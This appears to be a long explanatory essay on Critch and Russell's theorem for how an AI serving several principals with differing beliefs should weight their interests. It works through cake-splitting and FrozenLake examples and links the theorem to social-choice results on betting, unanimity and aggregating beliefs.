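- If r is exactly 1/3, giving the cake to Bob and splitting it tie at 20. The robot may choose between them by colour, but it never gives Alice more than half, so she expects at most 20.
- If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake and both expect 20.
- If r is 2/3 or more, the first two cases apply with the names reversed, and Bob expects at most 20.

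For any r, at least one person expects 20 or less and would prefer the bet. Ties need separate treatment because a robot with fixed weights might otherwise place the bet by breaking a tie one way for red and the other way for green.

The bet does maximise a weighted sum if we apply the weights before the robot looks, and calculate each person's expected utility with that person's own probabilities. Let Alice's starting weight be w and Bob's 1 − w. If the cake is red, the robot's three actions add these amounts to the sum:

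- Giving Alice the cake adds w · 0.9 · 30 = 27w.
- Splitting it adds w · 0.9 · 20 + (1 − w) · 0.1 · 20 = 2 + 16w.
- Giving it to Bob adds (1 − w) · 0.1 · 30 = 3 − 3w.

Giving Alice the cake is best when 27w is at least 2 + 16w, which means w is at least 2/11. By the same calculation, giving Bob a green cake is best when w is at most 9/11. The bet is therefore optimal for any starting weight between 2/11 and 9/11 (roughly 18 to 82 per cent), and other policies are optimal outside that range.

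| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

No starting weight makes the robot always split the cake evenly, whatever the cake's colour. The even split was Pareto-optimal when Alice and Bob shared a prior, but now that their priors differ, both would trade it for the bet.

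### What the AI sees and does

The general result covers a long series of observations and actions. Critch and Russell describe the AI's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step, the world is in a state that the AI cannot see directly. The AI receives an observation whose probability depends on the state, such as a reading from a sensor that is sometimes wrong. The AI then acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, and the AI remembers everything it has observed and done.

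Alice and Bob each have their own description of this process. They may disagree about how the world starts, how it responds to the AI's actions, how reliable the sensors are, and even what the possible states are. Each also has a utility function over the whole sequence of states. Their descriptions need to share only the AI's possible actions, its possible observations and the number of steps, so that any policy for Alice's version of the problem is also a policy for Bob's.

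People may therefore disagree about the instruments rather than the world. In the versions of the cake example by Critch alone and by Desai and colleagues, Alice and Bob agree about what is in the room but disagree about whether the robot's sensors will give the cake a red or a green tint. The numbers and the bet are unchanged.

### The theorem

Let h be the history of observations and actions so far. P_A(h) is the probability Alice initially gave to the observations in h, supposing the AI took the actions in h. EU_A(a; h) is the utility she would expect, after updating her beliefs on h, if the AI now took action a and then kept to its policy. P_B(h) and EU_B(a; h) are the same quantities for Bob.

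Critch and Russell's *Pareto-optimal control theorem* states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some non-negative starting weights w_A and w_B, it always chooses an action a with the highest value of

w_A · P_A(h) · EU_A(a; h) + w_B · P_B(h) · EU_B(a; h).

(As before, a starting weight of zero guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality.)

The formula differs from a fixed weighted sum in two ways. The AI judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the AI has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so Alice has 90 per cent of the total weight. This is more than two thirds, so she gets the cake.

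P_A(h) takes the AI's actions as given because both principals know its policy. The AI's choice of action surprises neither of them, so it should not count in favour of either one's beliefs.

Critch and Russell compare the changing weights to the settling of a bet. Two people might bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, although neither would base any decision on the answer. The person holding the stakes then needs to know Jackson's birth year to decide who gets the money. In the same way, the colour of the cake affects the robot's decision, although neither of its owners cares about the colour.

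Such bets can be asymmetrical. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't. If they appear, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's rises by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If they don't, it falls by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Starting from equal weights, Alice would have 82 per cent of the total in the first case and 11 per cent in the second. She accepts these terms because she thinks the Horsemen are far more likely to appear than not.

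Alice and Bob both expect to gain influence. Before the robot sees the cake, each sees a 90 per cent chance of ending up with 90 per cent of the weight and a 10 per cent chance of ending up with 10 per cent, so each expects 82 per cent on average.

### The proof by a weighted coin

The supporting-line argument works without a shared prior, because the reachable set is convex whatever beliefs each person uses to calculate their expected utility. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w_A · EU_A + w_B · EU_B for some weights, where each expectation uses that person's own prior. This sum scores whole policies, so we still have to derive a rule for each decision from it.

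1. Imagine that someone tosses a coin before the AI starts, and that it lands heads with probability w_A and tails with probability w_B. On heads, the world works as Alice believes and the AI's aim is to maximise her utility. On tails, the world works as Bob believes and the aim is to maximise his. The AI never sees the coin.
2. In this imaginary problem, the expected utility of a policy is w_A times what Alice expects from it plus w_B times what Bob expects. The best policies for the imaginary problem are therefore the policies that maximise the weighted sum.
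3. The imaginary problem has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. An optimal policy for such a problem must choose, after every history that could occur, an action with the highest expected utility given that history. Otherwise the AI could improve the policy by changing that one choice. This is the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality.
4. Observations are evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after history h is w_A · P_A(h) divided by w_A · P_A(h) + w_B · P_B(h). The probability of tails has w_B · P_B(h) on top and the same denominator.
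5. The expected utility of action a is the probability of heads times EU_A(a; h) plus the probability of tails times EU_B(a; h). The shared denominator is the same for every action, so the AI can ignore it. What remains is the formula in the theorem.

If a history occurs that both principals thought impossible, the formula gives every action a score of zero, so the AI may do anything. This doesn't lower expected utility under either person's prior, but the designers would presumably want some default for such cases.

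The coin is a mathematical device, and using it doesn't require believing that being right about cakes makes Alice's wishes morally correct. Critch notes that tying "is" to "ought" in this way usually counts as a mistake, but he suggests that it may describe how some people experience moral questions. If a person's outlook mixes several pairs of beliefs and values, shifting towards one pair after seeing new evidence might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

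### Fixed weights when beliefs agree

If Alice and Bob have the same prior, P_A(h) and P_B(h) are equal after every history h. The AI can divide the formula by this common factor, leaving w_A · EU_A(a; h) + w_B · EU_B(a; h) with the original weights. Both expectations use the same probabilities, so the AI maximises the expected value of a single function, w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's formula as a corollary in this way.

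The weights also stay fixed if people disagree only about things that the AI never observes, but the policy may still exploit the disagreement. Suppose one of two sealed boxes contains a cake and the other is empty. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is in the left box, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is in the right one. The AI can give Alice the left box and Bob the right one without opening either, and each will expect 27. Neither weight changes, because the AI has observed nothing.

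Later agreement doesn't restore the original weights. Once the robot has shown everyone a red cake, Alice and Bob agree on its colour, but Alice still has nine times Bob's weight. If the same robot goes on to choose their holiday, that ratio applies there too. It will change again only when they differ about another observation.

### Whose beliefs the AI uses

In the formula, the AI uses Alice's beliefs about the cake to judge what is good for Alice, and Bob's beliefs to judge what is good for Bob. It has no beliefs of its own about the cake. The essay *Policy Alignment* defends the same idea for an AI with a single user, arguing that the AI should choose the actions that are best from the human's perspective. The usual approach takes only the utility function from the human and uses the AI's beliefs. The two approaches can lead to different actions when the human and the AI have different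 beliefs.

The alternative is to combine people's beliefs first. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) uses a rule that averages people's beliefs and adds up their utilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of Alice's and Bob's beliefs is that red and green are equally likely. The bet then gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, for a total of 1, while an even split gives them about 0.67 each, for a total of about 1.33. A robot that followed this rule would split the cake, even though both its owners would have preferred the bet.

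### How fast the weights move

A red cake changes the ratio of weights by a factor of nine because Alice and Bob disagree so strongly. Smaller disagreements have the same effect if the AI makes enough observations. Suppose it rains on 60 per cent of days. Alice always gives rain a probability of 60 per cent, and Bob always gives it 50 per cent. Each day with rain multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

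In 100 days there will typically be 60 with rain and 40 without, so the ratio becomes 1.2⁶⁰ · 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. After 500 days with the same proportion of rain, it is about 23,600, and Bob's interests count for almost nothing even though he was never badly wrong on any particular day.

He would do much better if he learned. Suppose he starts by considering every frequency of rain from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, and updates his forecast each day. The table compares this Bob with the one who sticks to 50 per cent, assuming equal starting weights and rain on exactly 60 per cent of days.

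| Days observed | Alice's weight against a fixed Bob | Alice's weight against a learning Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 7.5 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |
| 200 | 56 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 500 | 23,600 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

The Bob who learns loses more weight at first, because his early forecasts are worse than a steady 50 per cent. Later his forecasts approach Alice's, and the ratio grows slowly. Over a long period, a person loses far more weight by holding on to a slightly wrong belief than by starting in ignorance.

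Luck matters too, at least early on. If it rains on only 55 of the first 100 days, the ratio is just below 1, so the Bob who always says 50 per cent is slightly ahead, even though Alice's forecast is correct. He has about an 18 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 days and about a 1 per cent chance after 500.

A change in weights doesn't always change what the AI does. When the robot divides a cake whose colour nobody disputes, Alice gets all of it only once her share of the weight exceeds two thirds, making her weight more than twice Bob's. Until then, the weather doesn't affect how the robot cuts the cake.

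### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a small agent to watch this happen. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test program in which an agent crosses a grid by moving north, south, east or west. Their version has two goals. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

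The agent treats its starting weights as the probabilities that it is in principal 1's world or principal 2's. Desai and colleagues calculated its policy in advance with a standard planning method, then ran the agent in both worlds.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2 in the top right corner, but after eight moves it turned downwards, towards goal 1. Principal 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 1, and principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's had therefore risen by a factor of about 6.

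In the second run the ice was slippery, and the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A weight of zero stays at zero, because the AI updates weights by multiplying them. If principal 1 had allowed a 1 per cent chance of failure, the same slip would have cut that principal's relative weight by a factor of 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

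Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would still expect as the agent acted, since someone who expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to withdraw. At each point along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's version of the world, starting from the agent's current position and weights, and averaged the reward. In the slippery world, principal 1 knew after the first slip that the agent would never reach goal 1. In the world without slips, principal 2's expectations stayed high until the ninth frame and then fell sharply.

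Principal 2 was optimistic for so long because of the belief that a fifth of all moves fail. If that were true, the chance of at least one failure in the next eight moves would be 83 per cent, and a single failure would give principal 2 all the weight. The losing side may therefore notice that it is losing only shortly before the AI stops pursuing that side's goal.

The experiment illustrates the theorem but tests little beyond it, because the agent followed a policy calculated from the same mathematics. The referees, whose reports the conference NeurIPS (2018) published, asked for more and larger experiments. One pointed out that the grid has very few states and that the agent can see exactly where it is, although the theory is about worlds it sees only in part. The same referee objected to the framework's name, "negotiable reinforcement learning". A reinforcement learner improves by trying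 actions and receiving rewards, whereas this agent had both models of the world before it started and only had to plan.

### Persistent disagreement

The theorem assumes that the principals have *common knowledge* of the policy and of one another's priors. Each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The theorem also assumes that they still disagree once they have this knowledge. Critch and Russell describe this as an equilibrium in which each person has heard the other's opinion and does not want to revise their own any further.

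Some economists think reasonable people could never be in this position. A theorem by Robert Aumann shows that two people who start from the same prior must have the same current beliefs if those beliefs are common knowledge. In a podcast interview with Critch, Filan (2020) asked whether it is then irrational for Alice and Bob to keep disagreeing. Critch replied that people start from different priors because they differ in their genes, culture and education.

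That answers the objection from Aumann, but Critch also criticised the other assumption, which his own theorem needs. He doubted that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people may think they disagree about whether a lack of privacy will leave users distressed, without having checked that they mean the same thing by "distressed". In his experience, a longer conversation always uncovers some confusion or difference in information. If he is right, an AI built on the theorem will often settle bets that its principals would have called off if they had talked longer.

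Another problem arises when people have different information. If Alice learns that Bob has already been to the bakery, she should treat his forecast as evidence rather than as an opinion to bet against. Critch suggests that she might offer him some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. One method would be to have each person state their beliefs as a function of the other's, then look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both functions. But there may be several such pairs, and the method doesn't determine which to use.

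People also change their minds by thinking, without observing anything new. The formula can't represent this, because it fixes each person's prior at the start and then updates it only on the AI's observations. Critch told Filan that this was a major shortcoming of the framework. The model also doesn't let the principals intervene once the AI is running. It treats the AI as separate from the world it acts on, which would be a poor description of a program that others can copy or simulate.

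### Outside options and fairness

Everything above also assumes that the principals want a Pareto-optimal policy. One NeurIPS referee doubted this, because people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. Critch wants Pareto-optimality for a practical reason. Each party has some fallback if the negotiations fail, and a mediator may not know how good it is. Improving the shared plan for one party without making it worse for the other raises the chance that both will do better under the plan than under their fallbacks. Critch told Filan that he did not mean the theorem as advice on how to treat people, and that he expected some of the behaviour it describes to lead to bad outcomes.

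The theorem does not ensure that a plan gives each person more than their fallback. If Alice and Bob could each get 20 without the robot, only the middle one of the five policies in the table above would satisfy both. Lotteries between neighbouring policies may satisfy them too, but the weights alone cannot select a particular lottery. At a starting weight of exactly 9/11 for Alice, the bet, worth (27, 27), ties with the next policy, worth (29, 18), and with every lottery between them. Bob would reject the lotteries worth less than 20 to him. Critch proposes changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the reachable set is curved and each point on it has its own weights.

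### When it pays to understate a belief

*Kelly betting* is a rule for how much money to bet, given the odds and the bettor's own probability of winning. The essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* shows that the theorem changes people's weights exactly as if everyone had bet their weight by this rule. In the cake example, Alice divides her weight of 0.5 in proportion to her beliefs, with 0.45 on red and 0.05 on green. Bob puts 0.05 on red and 0.45 on green. If the cake is red, those who bet on red share all the staked weight in proportion to their bets on red, so Alice ends up with 0.9 and Bob with 0.1, the same weights that Bayes' rule gives.

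The essay argues that a self-interested person would be odd to bet this way. Kelly betting makes sense for someone who values each doubling of the stake equally. But a small change in weight usually has no effect on what the AI does, while at some tipping point it has a large one. A selfish bettor would care only about these tipping points. The bets benefit the group by keeping its policy Pareto-optimal, but they may not be the bets that any member would choose alone.

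The cake example shows what a selfish bettor would do instead. Suppose the robot relies on reported beliefs and starts with equal weights. Bob reports his beliefs truthfully, but Alice reports 50 per cent, as if she had no idea what colour the cake will be.

| Alice reports | Her weight if red | Her weight if green | Red cake | Green cake | What she really expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% red | 90% | 10% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 |
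| 50% red | 83% | 36% | All to Alice | Split | 29 |

Alice understates her confidence so that she keeps just enough weight to get half of a green cake and still has more than enough to get all of a red one. Her expected share of the weight falls from 82 to 79 per cent, but she expects more cake. Bob now expects 18 instead of 27. If he also understates his confidence, the robot concludes that they agree, splits the cake whatever its colour, and leaves each of them with 20.

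People gain weight by supplying a model that predicts well, but as the example shows, more weight does not always mean a better outcome. One of the NeurIPS referees had hoped that shifting weights would end cheating by rewarding good predictions. Critch listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems, and the game that Fickinger and colleagues later analysed covers only the reporting of preferences.

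### Differences in patience and undecided beliefs

In Critch and Russell's theorem, the weights change with what the AI observes, but weights can also change with time alone, even when everyone agrees about the facts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deals with people who differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose a year's delay reduces the value of a benefit by 10 per cent for Alice and by half for Bob. In a weighted sum calculated at the start, her weight relative to his grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 with each year of delay, so after five years it is about 19 times what it was. An AI that keeps to its original plan will therefore favour the more patient person more and more. It must also know how long it has been running, which makes its reward non-Markovian, meaning that the reward depends on the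 past as well as on the present state of the world.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) drops the assumption that people have exact probabilities. Each person instead has a set of priors and ranks one option above another only if it is better under every prior in the set. The paper sets aside agreements like the cake bet, which arise only because people differ in both interests and beliefs. Under its proposal, society follows individuals' rankings where their interests coincide. In one example, a reform gives two people the same utility, 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other.

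Suppose the status quo is worth 0 to both Alice and Bob, so the reform is better only if the good state has a probability above 70 per cent. Alice's probabilities for the good state range from 50 to 80 per cent and Bob's from 60 to 90 per cent, so neither can say whether the reform is an improvement. A planner who settled on 80 per cent, which is within both ranges, would adopt the reform, with an expected utility of 10. The second unanimity condition, which Kurata and Nakamura apply to lotteries, rules this out because neither person finds the reform at least as good as the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura prove that society must then form a prior from every combination of the individuals' priors. Any average of Alice's 50 per cent and Bob's 60 per cent makes the reform worse than the status quo, so the planner must remain as undecided as they are.

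## Should better predictors get more say?

When the robot's weights follow predictive accuracy, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the cake, compared with 20 from an even split, so both would agree to this before the robot looks. If everybody with a claim on an AI wants it to settle their bets, it is hard to see who could object. Forbidding it may not achieve much either, because if the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob can agree privately that whoever is right about the colour gets both halves, with the same result.

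### Syndicates and markets

Groups that share money have reason to make the same kind of bet. Robert Wilson (1968), in *The Theory of Syndicates*, studied a group whose members must divide an uncertain payoff. In each possible state s of the world, a Pareto-optimal division maximises

Σ w_i · p_i(s) · u_i(x_i),

where x_i is member i's share, p_i(s) is the probability that i gives to the state, and w_i is i's starting weight. At the best division, moving a pound from one member to another cannot raise the sum. The product of a member's weight, the probability that member gave to the state and the utility that member would get from one more pound must therefore be the same for everyone who receives a share. If the members agree on the probabilities, each share depends only on the size of the payoff. If they disagree, it also depends on which state occurs, even when the payoff is the same in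 every state.

Suppose Alice and Bob have £100 to divide, they start with equal weights, and each person's utility is the logarithm of the money they get. Their shares are proportional to w_i · p_i(s), so Alice gets £90 if the cake is red and £10 if it is green, and Bob gets the rest. Each finds this gamble as good as £72 for certain, while an equal division would guarantee each of them £50. When the cake is red, the shares match the weights of 90 and 10 per cent that the robot gives Alice and Bob after seeing it.

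Markets can produce this shift without any planner. Alvaro Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, asked which traders survive in the long run. Their main results concern *complete* markets, where traders can buy or sell a claim on any future event. Such markets lead to a Pareto-optimal allocation, so Wilson's condition applies, with starting weights that reflect what each trader owned at the beginning. Suppose Alice multiplies the value of a benefit by β_A for each period of delay, and Bob by β_B. After t periods and a history h, the ratio of her weight to his is

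(w_A / w_B) · (β_A / β_B)^t · P_A(h) / P_B(h).

If they are equally patient, only accuracy moves this ratio, and a trader who keeps predicting worse than another ends up with almost nothing. This conclusion depends on several conditions:

- *Equal patience.* In the earlier example of the rain forecasts, accuracy alone raises the ratio of Alice's weight to that of the Bob who never learns by about 2 per cent a day. But if a day's delay costs 5 per cent of a benefit's value for Alice and 2 per cent for Bob, impatience lowers the ratio by about 3 per cent a day. Alice is then the one who disappears, despite her perfect forecasts.
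- *Bounded wealth.* The total amount to be shared must stay within fixed limits. In an economy that grows forever, a trader's relative weight can shrink towards zero while their consumption does not.
- *Complete markets.* Blume and Easley show that a trader with false beliefs can drive out one with true beliefs if some claims are unavailable. An optimist may save more, for instance, and so grow richer.

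These results explain who ends up rich, but not who should. A trader who bets badly loses money but may still have wages and legal rights. A principal who loses weight in an AI's objective, by contrast, loses influence over everything the AI does, including decisions unrelated to the bet.

### A lower total, whatever the colour

Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the cake bet, but it is certain to give them a lower total than an even split. Their expectations from the bet add up to 54, while the actual total is always 30, compared with 40 for an even split.

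A defender of the bet can object that adding 20 and 20 assumes a common scale, which choices among gambles don't provide. But the bet also fails a test that needs no common scale. Choose any single probability that the cake is red, other than 0 or 1, and use it to calculate what the bet is worth to both people. Some other policy is then better for at least one of them and no worse for the other:

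- At 50 per cent, both do better with an even split, as we saw when they shared a prior.
- At 90 per cent, which is Alice's own estimate, the bet is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. The robot could instead run a lottery that gives Alice the whole cake with probability 70 per cent and otherwise splits it. This is also worth 27 to her, but 6 to him.

The bet is therefore Pareto-optimal only because the calculation uses two incompatible estimates. *Despite Absolute Information Advantages, All Investors Incur Welfare Loss* (2024) makes the same criticism of financial markets, where investors who disagree may gain from trade only when the gains are calculated with their own probabilities. The paper recalculates each group's welfare with objective probabilities.

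An AI rarely has objective probabilities. Its designers may not know whether Alice or Bob is right, and a defender can say that they should not overrule both. This objection fails in the cake example because the calculation above shows that the bet does badly at every probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the designers can reject it without deciding who is right about the colour.

### The duel

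The best-known example of a bad agreement comes from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would be fatal. For someone who wins with probability p, the expected utility of the duel is p − 5(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. Each man is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim that society should not treat this agreement as a reason in favour of the duel, but they do not claim that society should stop the men from fighting.

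In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people agree on a choice but for different reasons. He assumes that people are rational and can state their reasons, but argues that a preference is not by itself a reason for an outside observer to favour anything. A smoker, for example, may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him overall. The observer therefore has to look at why people prefer what they do. In the cake example, Alice's reason for the bet is that the cake will be red and Bob's is that it will be green, so the robot cannot accept both reasons.

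Rules for making decisions can win support in the same way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters favour an amendment, others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the electorate shares its view. If someone proposes that the amendment should need a two-thirds majority, everyone supports the rule because each side expects to win under it.

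Defenders of the bet can appeal to consent. Mongin himself distinguishes the Pareto principle, which concerns what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, which concerns what they decide. Voters might, for strategic reasons, unanimously elect a president whom some of them ranked last, and Mongin doubts that such cases discredit democratic sovereignty. If Alice and Bob have signed an agreement, the robot has a reason to honour the bet even if the bet was a poor idea. This reason is weaker if the designers merely infer that people would agree, or if the signers are staking what belongs to others, as when two governments, each sure of winning, wager their citizens' interests.

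### Accuracy about what?

How well someone predicts the colour of a cake has no bearing on how much their hunger matters. People often predict well because they have had more schooling, more time or better data, and a rule that gives more weight to accurate predictors extends those advantages to every decision the AI makes. Young children would soon count for very little because they predict badly.

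Observations of unimportant things can change the weights. Suppose the robot's camera produces a million random readings from electrical noise, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Alice's model puts the chance of a 1 at 50 per cent, and Bob's puts it at 49.5 per cent. Each reading is very weak evidence, but after all of them the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's will typically have grown by a factor of far more than a billion. Bob's small error then leaves him with almost no say in any decision, including those unrelated to the camera.

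A defender can reply that Alice and Bob would agree on one model of the camera before they start, since Critch and Russell apply their theorem only to disagreements that remain after each side has heard the other. That is a fair answer for a camera, but it is less convincing for an AI that observes thousands of things at once, because few people could state their beliefs about all of them, let alone negotiate over them.

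Losses on this scale are typical of Pareto-optimal betting. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) studies rules for collecting forecasts from people who bet money on them. It cites a definition of Pareto-optimality under which people who disagree must each lose their whole stake in at least one outcome. If someone were sure to keep part of their stake, they and a person who disagreed with them could still agree on another bet that both expected to win. Protecting people from losing everything therefore means giving up some bets that both sides want.

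### Misreporting and walking out

As we saw, Alice expects 29 rather than 27 if she understates her confidence. *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing* (2012) finds that people who share risks also have a motive to misstate their beliefs, as well as the risks they already carry. *Diverse Beliefs* (2010) analyses a market in which traders submit demands based on beliefs they pretend to have, and derives a condition under which a trader ends up better off.

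In a large market, traders have little temptation to misreport, because one trader's report hardly affects the price. Similarly, when an AI has a great many principals, a person who cares about the logarithm of their weight and is too small to affect the total does best by reporting honestly. The temptation is much stronger for the couple with one robot and the two states with one AI, because each party supplies half of the forecasts. Rules designed to reward honest forecasts have also faced conflicts between aims. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* lists eight properties that such a rule should have, including Pareto-optimality, and reports that no existing rule has them all.

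The person who loses the bet may also back out of the deal. Critch and Russell suggest that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, but only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract once the bets are settled. Suppose either person can unplug the robot any time before it cuts the cake, and that they would then squabble over the cake and get 10 each. If the cake is red, Bob is due to get nothing, so he unplugs the robot, and if it is green, Alice does the same. The bet is then worth 10 to each of them instead of 27. The even split survives because it gives each of them 20, which is more than the 10 they would get by unplugging the robot.

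The chance of a large gain attracts Bob to the agreement, but a large loss would give him a reason to leave. Between two states this would be serious, because a state that left might build its own AI and restart the race that the shared system was meant to prevent. The designers could guarantee everyone a minimum share of the weight. In the cake example, however, Bob needs at least a third of the weight to get half of a red cake, so a lower minimum would not help him, and any minimum above a third would cancel the bet. A minimum would help more over a long series of decisions, because someone with a tenth of the weight can still win on matters that the others hardly care about.

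Letting accuracy shift the weights is easiest to defend when the parties have knowingly agreed to it, the stakes are limited and nobody else bears the loss. None of these conditions is likely to hold when a powerful AI serves two states for decades.

### The impossibility theorem

An alternative is to give the AI one set of probabilities and one weighted sum of utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved that this conflicts with full respect for unanimity. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) summarises their result: if people disagree about the probabilities, a planner who maximises expected utility and follows every unanimous preference must be following a single person.

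We can see why with Alice and Bob, assuming that each of them cares about something that doesn't matter to the other.

1. Suppose the AI thinks red and green equally likely, and someone offers a gamble that affects only Alice. She gains 1 if the cake is red and loses 3 if it is green.
2. Alice expects 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 3 = 0.6, so she wants the gamble. Bob is indifferent. An AI that respects unanimity must find the gamble at least as good as nothing.
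3. By the AI's own probabilities, Alice can expect 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 3 = −1. If her weight is positive, the AI rejects the gamble and violates unanimity.
4. A suitable gamble of this kind exists whenever the AI's probability differs from Alice's. An AI that gives her a positive weight must therefore think that red has a 90 per cent chance. By the same reasoning, an AI that gives Bob a positive weight must think it has a 10 per cent chance.
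5. The AI cannot think both, so somebody's weight is zero.

Critch and Russell's robot avoids this result because it has no probability of its own for a red cake. Peitler and Schlag sort the other ways to avoid it into two groups. Some economists, such as Sprumont, keep full unanimity and weaken the requirement that society maximise expected utility. Others weaken unanimity instead.

Being less sure of their probabilities can make people easier to serve together, but Nakamura shows that this depends on treating every figure within a range as equally plausible. If Alice thinks the chance of rain is between 50 and 70 per cent, and Bob thinks it is between 60 and 80, the AI can count them both by using the range they share, 60 to 70. In Nakamura's model, each person instead attaches a penalty to every probability, which is zero for the most plausible and higher for less plausible ones. He proves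 that the planner can give everyone a positive weight only if some probability has a penalty of zero for everybody. If Alice finds 60 per cent most plausible and Bob finds 61, the AI must ignore one of them, even if each regards the other's figure as almost as good. Nakamura notes a parallel in earlier work on markets, where whether people can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation without betting depends on whether the probabilities they find most plausible overlap.

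Even identical beliefs may not be enough when people can be undecided. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* shows that the second unanimity condition, which says society can't hold a ranking that nobody holds, leads to an impossibility even when everyone has the same set of priors. In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob both think the chance of red is somewhere from 30 to 70 per cent. At 70 per cent the bet is worth 21 to Alice, more than the split, so she can't say that the split is at least as good. Bob can't either, because the bet is worth 21 to him at 30 per cent. An AI that follows the condition then can't judge the split at least as good as the bet, although the split has the higher total at every probability.

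### Unanimity where people agree on the odds

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond to their duel by narrowing the unanimity condition. Under their *restricted Pareto condition*, society must be indifferent between two options if every individual is indifferent and everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the outcomes. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with the probability weights adding up to 1.

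The second part may be surprising, because the condition applies only where beliefs already agree. The proof starts with an event to which everyone assigns a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose the AI assigns it 60 per cent and prefers some outcome x to another outcome y. The AI then prefers "x if the event happens, otherwise y" to "y if the event happens, otherwise x". Each individual is indifferent, because both options give an even chance of x. This breaks the condition, so the AI must also assign 50 per cent. Lyapunov's theorem on the range of such probabilities then extends the result to all other events. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) uses the same step to derive averaged beliefs from a different condition, which it calls restricted sovereignty.

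An AI can weight people's beliefs quite differently from their interests. It could rely mostly on a meteorologist's forecasts and still count her interests no more than anyone else's. With equal weights on interests, the robot splits the cake and the duel scores 1 − 5 = −4, whatever the AI believes about the colour or the winner. But the designers then have to give up policies such as the bet, which everyone involved would have chosen.

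Averaging also creates a problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports that the cake is red, and both Alice and Bob accept that figure. Alice's probability for red rises from 90 to 97 per cent, and Bob's from 10 to 31 per cent. The probability the AI should now give to red depends on whether it averages theirs before or after updating.

| Order of steps | Simple average | Geometric average |
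|---|---|---|
| Average first, then update | 80% | 80% |
| Update first, then average | 64% | 80% |

A geometric average multiplies n people's probabilities, takes the nth root and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) reports that Dietrich (2021) obtained a result like that of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, but with geometric averages, which are compatible with Bayesian updating. But if one person gives an event zero probability, the average is also zero, whatever everyone else believes.

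Simple averaging followed by updating is attractive because Bayes' rule still rewards accuracy, as it does in Critch and Russell's theorem, but only with influence over what the AI believes. The 80 per cent in the table is also a weighted average of Alice's and Bob's updated beliefs, with 74 per cent of the weight on hers and 26 per cent on his. These weights are proportional to the probabilities they gave to the sensor's report, so the AI now trusts Alice more about facts, while the weights on their interests stay the same.

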